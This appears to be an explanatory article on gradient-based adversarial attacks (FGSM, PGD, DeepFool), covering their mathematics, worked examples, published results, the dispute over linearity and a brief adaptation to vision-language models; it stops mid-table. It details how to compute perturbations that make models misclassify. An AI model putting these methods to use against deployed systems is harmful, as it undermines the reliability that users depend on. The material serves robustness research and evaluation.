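# Gradient-based adversarial attacks (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool) and their adaptation to vision-language models

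## What a gradient-based attack does

A gradient-based adversarial attack computes a small change to an input, usually an image, that makes a machine-learning model get that input wrong. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change, one number for every pixel and colour channel, the perturbation. The attack finds the perturbation using the model's gradients, which are the slopes of its error. Engineers also use gradients to train models. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), DeepFool and projected gradient descent (PGD), all designed for image classifiers, appeared between 2014 and 2017 and became standard. Researchers have since adapted such attacks to vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image together with text.

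*Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, opens with a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They multiply a pattern that looks like television static by 0.005 and add it to the photograph. The classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person sees the same pig in both pictures. The pattern was computed specifically for this photograph and this classifier.

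Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect in deep networks. They slightly changed photographs of unrelated subjects, and AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet recognition contest the year before, labelled every altered picture they showed an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.006508 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified about half correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none of the computed examples right. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with discovering the effect independently in the same year, and notes that researchers had already fooled simple linear spam filters in 2004.

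### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel and colour channel, so a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, split the function into two stages. The network proper turns the image $x$ into one raw score per class; these scores are the logits, $z = Z(x)$. A fixed formula, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities:

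$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, and the classifier's label is the class with the largest one.

Training also requires a single number for how wrong the model is on an image whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Suppose a two-class model gives a photograph a logit of 2 for "pig" and 0 for "airliner". The softmax makes that 88% and 12%, and the loss for the label "pig" is 0.13. If the logits move to 0.5 and 1, "pig" drops to 38%, the loss climbs to 0.97 and the label flips. The loss has a floor of zero and no ceiling, so it can go on rising long after the label has changed.

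The loss depends both on the weights and on the pixels. Someone training a network takes the images as given, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves the weights downhill. An attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the pixels uphill. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, write the two problems in matching form:

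$$\text{training: } \min_\theta L(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Backpropagation, which computes the slopes of the loss for the weights, can also compute them for the input. The result is the pixel gradient $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little. These rates are exact only at the image for which the attacker computed them, and they become less reliable as the image changes.

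### How large a change may be

Without a limit on $\delta$ the problem is trivial, since the attacker could paste in a picture of an airliner. The limit is the budget, usually written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), and it has no meaning until one says how to measure the change. Two measures dominate:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

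The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ allows every value to change by up to $\varepsilon$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. One change can be larger than another under one norm and smaller under the other. If one value goes from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) and the rest stay the same, both norms equal 1. If all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image shift by 0.01, the L-infinity norm is 0.01, but the L2 norm is about 3.9.

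Comparing budgets across papers also requires checking the pixel scale. An image file normally stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. One grey level is then about 0.0039, and a budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 grey levels. A saved file holds only whole levels, so a change that survives saving and stays inside that budget is at most two levels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, used a budget of 0.007 in a demonstration on an ImageNet photograph. That budget was one grey level on the scale used by GoogLeNet, the network under attack, but would be nearly two on the 0-to-1 scale.

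The argument for such tiny budgets is that the right answer stays clear. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences smaller than one grey level, since the file format discards them. For larger budgets, the argument depends on what people can see, which the norms only approximate. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly measures what people see as similar, and they decline to pick a best one. For example, a small rotation looks harmless to a person but can be a large change in either norm.

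### Two forms of the problem, and two aims

An attacker can maximise the model's loss within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, called the budget, or search for the smallest perturbation that causes a given error. FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes FGSM as a one-step scheme for maximising the loss, and PGD as its more powerful multi-step version. *DeepFool* (2015) looks for the smallest perturbation, and defines an adversarial perturbation as the minimal one that changes the classifier's estimated label.

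The attacker's aim is a separate choice. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model leaves its original correct answer, whatever it says instead. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives an answer $t$ that the attacker chose in advance. Each aim combines with each form of the problem, and $C(x)$ below is the label that the classifier gives to $x$:

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
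| Fixed budget | maximise $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ subject to $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$ | minimise $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$ subject to $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$ |
| Smallest change | minimise $\lVert\delta\rVert$ subject to $C(x+\delta) \ne C(x)$ | minimise $\lVert\delta\rVert$ subject to $C(x+\delta) = t$ |

The sign in the FGSM formula depends on whether the attack maximises or minimises the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* uses a plus sign because the step increases the loss for the correct label, while Carlini and Wagner use a minus sign because their step decreases the loss for a target label.

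The 2013 attack was a targeted search for the smallest change, measured in the L2 norm. The condition "the classifier says $t$" is either true or false and has no slope to follow, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss term and minimised a sum instead:

$$c \cdot \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + L(\theta, x+\delta, t), \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If it is too high, the optimiser returns a tiny change that fails to produce the target label; if it is too low, the attack works but alters the image more than necessary. The attack therefore searches over values of $c$ and solves the whole problem again for each, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that itself takes many gradient evaluations. Goodfellow and colleagues complained about the amount of computation, which had made it impractical to generate such examples in bulk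 for training.

How much the choice of aim matters depends on the number of possible answers. In a two-way decision it hardly matters at all. Let $o$ be the opposite class, the label that the model did not give, and let $m = z_y - z_o$ be the gap between the two logits. Both losses depend on the image only through $m$, and differentiating them gives

$$\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) = -p_o \nabla_x m \qquad\qquad \nabla_x L(\theta, x, o) = p_y \nabla_x m$$

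Increasing the loss for $y$ and decreasing the loss for $o$ both move the pixels along $-\nabla_x m$. The gradients differ in length, but the direction of the step is the same because any probability that one class loses goes to the other.

With a thousand classes, that guarantee no longer holds. The probability taken from the correct label can go to any of the other 999, so an untargeted attack on a photograph of a dog may only change the predicted breed to a similar one. A targeted attack has to reach a particular label, which may be near or far. Carlini and Wagner therefore report targeted results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. They treat the untargeted attack as weaker, a quicker but often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the result closest to the original image.

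### Access and scores

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can compute the model's gradients. NIST defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but the architecture and weights are enough to compute gradients. Few outsiders have access to these for a commercial model. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner add that an attacker without such access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting images against the real one.

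Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still answers correctly, and the attack success rate is the share on which the attack achieves its aim. For an untargeted attack, the two add up to 100% if they are computed on the same set of images, but papers differ in which set they use. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then flips 720 of those. The success rate is 80% of the images the model originally labelled correctly. Robust accuracy is 20% on the same 900 images, but 18% on the full thousand. The other 100 images were already mislabelled before the attack, so counting them as successes would inflate the success rate. For a targeted attack, the two rates need not add up to 100% even on the same images, because the model can give a wrong answer other than the one the attacker chose.

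Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on the whole test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.25, the attack drove a shallow classifier to 99.9% error and a deeper "maxout" network to 89.4%, so robust accuracy was 0.1% and 10.6%. That budget, a quarter of the brightness range, is huge for a photograph, but they argue that it is reasonable for MNIST because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits.

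A smallest-change attack gives a distance for each image, while a fixed-budget attack shows only whether the attack succeeds within the budget. The robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ can be computed from these distances as the share of images the model originally got right whose smallest change exceeds $\varepsilon$ in the same norm.

That conversion assumes the attack found the smallest change, which no practical attack on a deep network guarantees. A successful attack proves that a bad perturbation exists, but a failed attack may only reflect a poor search. Carlini and Wagner explain that attacks establish an upper bound on a model's robustness, and that only a mathematical proof can establish a lower one. Their example was defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their stronger attacks succeeded against it on 100%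 of the images they tried.

### Models that reply in text

A generative VLM has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, a projector converts those into the form in which the language model takes in words, and the language model reads them along with the user's question and writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token and appends it to the text. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the three parts for the models that researchers most often attack. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, the projector is a simple linear map between a vision transformer and the language model Vicuna; InstructBLIP uses the more elaborate Q-Former instead. An attacker with white-box access can compute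 a pixel gradient through all three parts after choosing a text to make more or less probable. Scoring the result is harder because the model has no fixed list of classes. Asked whether a photograph shows a pig, it may reply "Yes", "A sow with two piglets" or something unrelated. An answer reader, which may be a program, another model or a person, has to sort such replies into classes before successes can be counted.

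## The fast gradient sign method

### Deriving the step

FGSM gives an approximate answer to the untargeted fixed-budget problem under an L-infinity limit. Maximising the loss of a deep network exactly is rarely practical, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with its straight-line approximation at the original image:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g^\top \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

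The first term is the loss on the original image, which does not depend on $\delta$. The second is a sum over pixel values, $g^\top\delta = \sum_i g_i\delta_i$. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker set each $\delta_i$ anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ without regard to the others, so each product can be maximised separately. Where the gradient is positive the best choice is $+\varepsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. Together these choices give the formula

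$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$.

For an image with three pixel values, a gradient of (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) and an L-infinity budget of 0.01, the perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and the predicted rise in loss is 0.0062. The third value moves as far as the first, although its effect on the loss is 25 times smaller, because an L-infinity budget limits each value's change separately. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the same derivation gives a step proportional to the gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon g / \lVert g\rVert_2$. In both versions, the attacker normally clips any value that falls outside the valid brightness range.

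FGSM takes one pass of backpropagation. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard report that it took 20 milliseconds for a handwritten digit on a small network, while the 2013 L-BFGS attack took more than 4 seconds.

A targeted version has to lower the loss for a chosen label $t$, so it steps the other way:

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\right)$$

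In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied this formula to ImageNet, targeting the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for each image. When there are only two classes, the targeted formula produces the same image as the untargeted one, because after the minus sign is applied, the two gradients differ only in length, which the sign function discards.

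### Why tiny changes add up

Changing each pixel by one or two grey levels can matter because the effects add up across the image. The simplest case is a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, $s = w^\top x$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes that score by $w^\top\delta$. If every $\delta_i$ has the same sign as its weight, every product is positive, so none of them cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues write the total change as $\varepsilon m n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to each input, $m$ is the average size of a weight, and $n$ is the number of inputs.

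For a 224-by-224 colour image, $n$ is 150,528. Suppose that every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and that the budget is also 0.01. Each pixel value then contributes only 0.0001, but the aligned perturbation moves the score by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 15$$

If coin flips replace the aligned signs, each pixel value still changes by exactly 0.01, but about half the contributions are negative and they mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $0.0001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.04$. The two perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 norms, yet the aligned one has about 388 times the effect, which is the square root of the number of inputs. If the score is a logit, adding 15 to it multiplies that class's odds against any other class by about 3.3 million, while adding 0.04 multiplies them by 1.04.

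This explains why a network can classify an image correctly under heavy random noise yet misclassify it when a faint computed pattern is added. It also explains why training on digits with random noise gave little protection in a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. The rate was 86.2% for a network trained with every pixel value randomly moved up or down by the full budget, and 90.4% for one trained with noise drawn uniformly from within the budget. In so many dimensions, random noise almost never lines up with the weights, so the noisy training images did not resemble the attack.

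### The results of 2014

For one kind of model FGSM involves no approximation. Logistic regression, a standard two-class method, computes a linear score $s = w^\top x + b$ and turns it into a probability. Write the correct label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, which rises whenever $ys$ falls, so the attacker only has to push $ys$ as low as possible. Because the score is linear, the lowest value within the budget is exactly

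$$y\,(w^\top x + b) - \varepsilon \lVert w\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. An image survives every perturbation in the budget if this number is positive, and FGSM flips its label if the number is negative.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on digits perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 0.25. Because FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for this model, no other attack with the same budget could have lowered its accuracy below 1%.

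The maxout network's result on all ten digits carries no such guarantee, because each of its hidden units outputs the largest of several linear functions, so a better attack might have fooled it more often. The network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%, against 79.3% for the shallow softmax classifier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network reached 87.15% error. The budget of 0.1 applied to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with 0.1 on the usual scale.

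### Where a single step fails

These were small networks, and FGSM does noticeably worse on a large ImageNet classifier. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, which mislabels roughly 22% of unaltered validation images. FGSM raised the error to between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget made little difference.

FGSM can overshoot because the loss is not linear in the input. The predicted rise, $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, grows in proportion to the budget, but the error in that prediction can grow with the budget's square. Suppose that moving every pixel value a distance $r$ in the FGSM direction changes the loss by $40r - 1000r^2$. At $r = 0.01$ the loss has risen by 0.3, while the linear prediction is 0.4. The loss peaks at $r = 0.02$ and returns to its starting value at $r = 0.04$. An attacker with a budget of 0.04 would do better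 to stop halfway, but FGSM always moves the full distance.

Kurakin and colleagues' targeted one-step attack shows the same overshoot in real measurements. With the least likely class as the target, an ordinary Inception v3 still gave the correct label to this share of the attacked images:

| Budget (grey levels) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

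The increase at the end comes from the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist. A budget of 16 allows every perturbation that a budget of 8 allows, so the true robust accuracy at 16 is at most 27.2%, which is at least 2.3 percentage points below the measured figure.

Very large FGSM perturbations drive accuracy towards zero because they destroy the image. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that accuracy stayed roughly constant for perturbations up to 32 grey levels, then slowly fell almost to zero at 128, by which point people could not recognise the image either.

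In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard used FGSM to estimate how large a perturbation each classifier could withstand, which meant choosing a perturbation budget. On some datasets, no budget they tried, however large, produced 100% error, so they used the smallest one that produced 90%. The paper describes FGSM's single step as only a coarse approximation of the best perturbation. FGSM therefore often overestimates robust accuracy, sometimes by a lot. The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, as PGD does.

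### The dispute over linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM along with an argument that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Engineers favour components that behave almost linearly because the resulting networks are easy to train, but a nearly linear function of many inputs is exposed to the adding-up effect described above. Researchers had previously suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was to blame. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely through the space of images, much as rational numbers are scattered among the reals.

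Goodfellow et al. gave further evidence for their hypothesis that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly. When they moved an image of a 4 steadily along the FGSM direction, the network's logits changed in nearly straight lines. The wrong labels persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes, which would not be expected if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. They also tested two other models on adversarial images computed against a maxout network. When a shallow softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a learned centre and is far from linear, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers conceded that their hypothesis did not account for all of the shared mistakes.

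Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the argument from dimension in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that the aligned change grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score it has to overturn, so the ratio between them stays the same. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 51, and trained a linear support vector machine, another standard two-class method, at each size. Both models had 2.7% error. The larger images were no easier to attack, since making either model misclassify 99% of the test digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel.

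The strength of this objection depends on how the weights relate to the image. In the example with 150,528 inputs, suppose every pixel value is 0.5. If the weights are all positive, the score is about 753 and a shift of 15 hardly matters. If their signs are random, the score is typically about 2 and a shift of 15 overwhelms it. Tanay and Griffin created their extra pixels by interpolation, so each new pixel mostly repeated its neighbours and the score grew along with the shift. Their experiment refutes the claim that more dimensions always make a model more vulnerable, but it does not rule out that they sometimes do.

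Their second objection is stronger. They built two classes of 100-by-100 images with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier separated the classes perfectly by ignoring the left half and weighting the right half evenly. Pushing an image from the black class across the boundary turned its right half grey and then white, so a person would have changed the label too. The classifier therefore had no adversarial examples, even though it was linear and had 10,000 inputs.

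Linearity alone therefore doesn't explain adversarial examples, and Tanay and Griffin proposed that the missing factor is the angle of the class boundary. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes correctly on that sheet and still tilt so far that it passes very close to every image. Tilting it barely reduces accuracy if the images vary little in the direction of the tilt. In one calculation, they tilted a boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle, in a direction with a millionth of the variance, and only 0.2% of the labels changed.

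Tanay and Griffin traced the tilt to overfitting. When they replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, a classifier trained with regularisation (a penalty that discourages fitting every training example) barely tilted. Without regularisation, it fitted the noise images perfectly and tilted to 97% of a right angle. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations then fooled this linear classifier, much like those that fool deep networks. They only hypothesised that the explanation extends to deep networks, and said they did not know how to regularise such networks effectively.

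*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured how linear a network is between an image and its adversarial counterpart, which neither side had checked. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and apply one linear function in each. The paper's algorithm finds every border between regions along a given line. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran it on lines from test images to FGSM images that had fooled the network, and on lines from the same test images to random perturbations of the same size. If the linear theory held in its strictest form, an image and its FGSM version would share a region, but the lines between them crossed many borders, and more than the lines in random directions did. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random crossings was 1.36, with the middle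 half of the cases between 0.99 and 1.76.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that crossing many borders would not contradict the theory if the gradient hardly changed at each one. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path, and the average error exceeded 250%. They concluded that this falsified the theory's basic assumption. They also found that the path crossed up to five times fewer borders in networks trained to resist attacks than in ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

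The 250% error means that a linear approximation does not describe the loss accurately, but FGSM can still work. The step succeeds as long as it produces a net increase in the loss. For example, if the gradient tripled in length and kept its direction, the error would be 200%, but the loss would rise more than the approximation predicts.

A narrower claim about slopes and dimension still stands, but its proofs concern untrained networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step along the gradient is enough to flip the sign of such a network's output. The step's length is roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, where $d$ is the number of input values. For 150,528 values, that is about 0.3%, ignoring constants. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks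 with General Activations* (2022) contains a similar one-step result for a broader class of networks.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) is more directly relevant to FGSM because it studies the sum $\sum_i |g_i|$, which sets the predicted rise in the loss. At the start of training, that sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs for many standard architectures. This is slower than the proportional growth in $\varepsilon m n$, which assumes that the weights keep their size as inputs are added, because engineers normally start larger layers with smaller weights. In the paper's experiments, the average size of the gradients was also closely related to how easily attacks succeeded, which suggests that slope accounts for an essential part of the vulnerability. But the square-root law is proved only for the start of training, and training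 can undo it. The classifier for half-black and half-white images had thousands of inputs, yet it learned weights that left an attacker nothing to exploit.

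## Projected gradient descent

To run PGD, an attacker picks a random starting point inside the budget, computes the pixel gradient there, and moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ (alpha) in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. A step may carry some values outside the budget or the valid brightness range, and the attacker then moves each of those back to the nearest permitted value. This correction is the projection, written $\Pi$ below:

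$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Under an L-infinity budget, projection clips each value $i$ to the range from $\max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ to $\min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$, where $x_i$ is its original brightness on the 0-to-1 scale. The attacker repeats the gradient calculation, step and projection a set number of times, keeps the best image found, and may then start again from another random point. The method is called descent because it minimizes the negative of the loss, which is the same as maximizing the loss.

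### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Kurakin and colleagues published most of this procedure in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, as the basic iterative method. It starts at the unaltered image and changes each pixel value by one grey level per step. For a budget of $\varepsilon$ grey levels, they took $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for 16. This was enough to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the method made Inception v3 misclassify more images than FGSM did at budgets below 48 grey levels, but larger budgets brought no further improvement. A version aimed at the least likely class made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

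Multi-step attacks are stronger against the model used to compute the images, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin et al.) reports that their images fool other models somewhat less often than images from single-step attacks. This is a disadvantage for an attacker who has to compute the images on a substitute model.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) cites that second paper for the multi-step attack and identifies it as essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method for constrained optimisation. The MIT team added random starting points and used them to study the shape of the loss. The two names still overlap in practice. In the CleverHans software library, documented in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), users of PGD can switch the random start on or off.

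### A curved loss, worked through

A loss with two pixel values is enough to show the difference between one step and several. Suppose a perturbation $(d_1, d_2)$ changes the loss by

$$d_1 + 2d_2 - 6d_1^2$$

and the budget is 0.5 in the L-infinity norm. The slope is $1 - 12d_1$ for the first value and always 2 for the second. At the starting point (0, 0) both slopes are positive, so FGSM moves to (0.5, 0.5). The gain there is $0.5 + 1 - 1.5 = 0$, and the attack has used its whole budget for nothing.

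Five steps of 0.1 from the same starting point go as follows:

| Step | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Gain in loss | Slope for $d_1$ at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.24 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.64 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.04 | −0.2 |

$d_1$ turns back as soon as its slope changes sign, while $d_2$ continues to the edge of the budget. The attack comes very close to the highest possible gain, which is about 1.042 at $d_1 = 1/12$. A sixth step would move $d_1$ back to 0 and $d_2$ to 0.6, which the projection clips to 0.5, and the gain would drop to 1.00. The attacker should therefore keep the best image rather than the last one, although many published implementations return the last.

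### What the random starts are for

In this example every starting point leads to the same peak, but a loss can have several peaks. Suppose that changing a single pixel value by $d$, with a budget of 0.5, changes the loss by $d - 8d^3$. The loss rises as $d$ increases from zero, so an attack that starts there and takes small steps climbs to a gain of about 0.14 at $d = 0.2$ and stays there. The best gain is 0.5, at $d = -0.5$, and the attack finds it only if it starts below about −0.2. A random starting point does so about 30% of the time, so ten random starts would all miss it only 3% of the time.

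The MIT team restarted PGD from many random points to explore as much of the loss as possible. They expected maximizing the loss to be hard because a deep network's loss has many peaks. In 20 runs from different starting points around the same image, the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps. They then ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. The peaks were about as far apart as two random points within the perturbation budget, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them.

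From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods rarely find them. The evidence for the clustering is also limited to ten small images and one loss function, cross-entropy.

### Steps, restarts and norm

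The MIT team's results on an MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01, show how much the settings can matter. The network had been trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and labelled 98.8% of the unaltered test digits correctly.

| Attack | Still correct |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
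| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

Restarts lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points even though the final losses were close together. For an image near the class boundary, a slightly higher loss may be enough to change the predicted label.

The number of steps times the step size should be at least $2\varepsilon$, because a random start can put a pixel value at one edge of the budget when the best value is at the other. With a budget of 0.3, forty steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4 of the full width of 0.6, while a hundred steps cover all of it. The team attacked its CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 grey levels and steps of 2. Seven steps, which cover 14 of the 16 levels, left 50.0% of the images correctly classified, and twenty steps left 45.8%. If accuracy keeps falling as steps are added, the attack was too short.

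When steps are too large, the loss oscillates. In the two-pixel example, steps of 0.5 make the gain alternate between 0 and 1.00. Steps of 0.01 are too small, and five of them gain only 0.135. Adding more steps does not fix a badly chosen step size. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four networks, with step sizes from a hundredth of the budget to twice the budget. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the highest value that Croce and Hein could reach by other means. They warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of steps.

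The norm determines both the form of the step and the projection. Under an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient, scaled to length $\alpha$. If the whole perturbation is then longer than $\varepsilon$, the attacker shrinks it to length $\varepsilon$. A sign step would suit this budget poorly, since a single step that changes every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by 0.01 already exceeds the L2 budget of 3 that Croce and Hein used on ImageNet. The step's length is fixed because the raw gradient of a very confident model would give steps too small to change anything.

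### When cross-entropy fails

An attack can have good step sizes and plenty of restarts and still fail because of its loss function. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \left(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each wrong class contributes to the loss gradient the difference between its logit gradient and the correct label's, multiplied by that class's probability. These probabilities approach zero as the model becomes certain of the correct label. With two classes and a logit gap of $m$, the wrong class's probability is $1/(1 + e^m)$, which is 0.0067 for a gap of 5 and about two billionths for a gap of 20. PGD still works with probabilities this small, since the sign function discards the gradient's length. But for a gap of 110 the probability is about $10^{-48}$, smaller than any positive number in the 32-bit format commonly used for neural networks.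 The computer rounds it to zero, which makes the gradient and its sign zero, so PGD doesn't change the pixels.

A model can have such gaps without being more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 100 leaves every label unchanged and makes every gap 100 times larger. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier that Atzmon and colleagues had published as a defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was exactly zero, and PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the same attack much more effective.

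Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working on the logits directly. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions for targeted attacks, among them this one:

$$f(x') = \max\left(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t\right)$$

This margin loss measures how far the target class $t$ trails the strongest other class, and it is zero once the target leads. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that this helps an attack seeking the smallest change, because once the model predicts the target label, the term drops out and the attack only shrinks the perturbation. PGD can use an untargeted version, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, which is positive exactly when the label has changed. Its gradient is the runner-up's logit gradient minus the correct label's, with no probability factor to shrink it.

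In a two-way decision, the margin loss and cross-entropy give the same sign step until rounding interferes. With more classes they can point in different directions, because cross-entropy only pushes down the probability of the correct label. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with ten classes in which two attacks start from the same image and use the same budget:

| | Correct label | Strongest wrong label | Cross-entropy loss | Result |
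|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacked image | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | fails |
| Second attacked image | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | succeeds |

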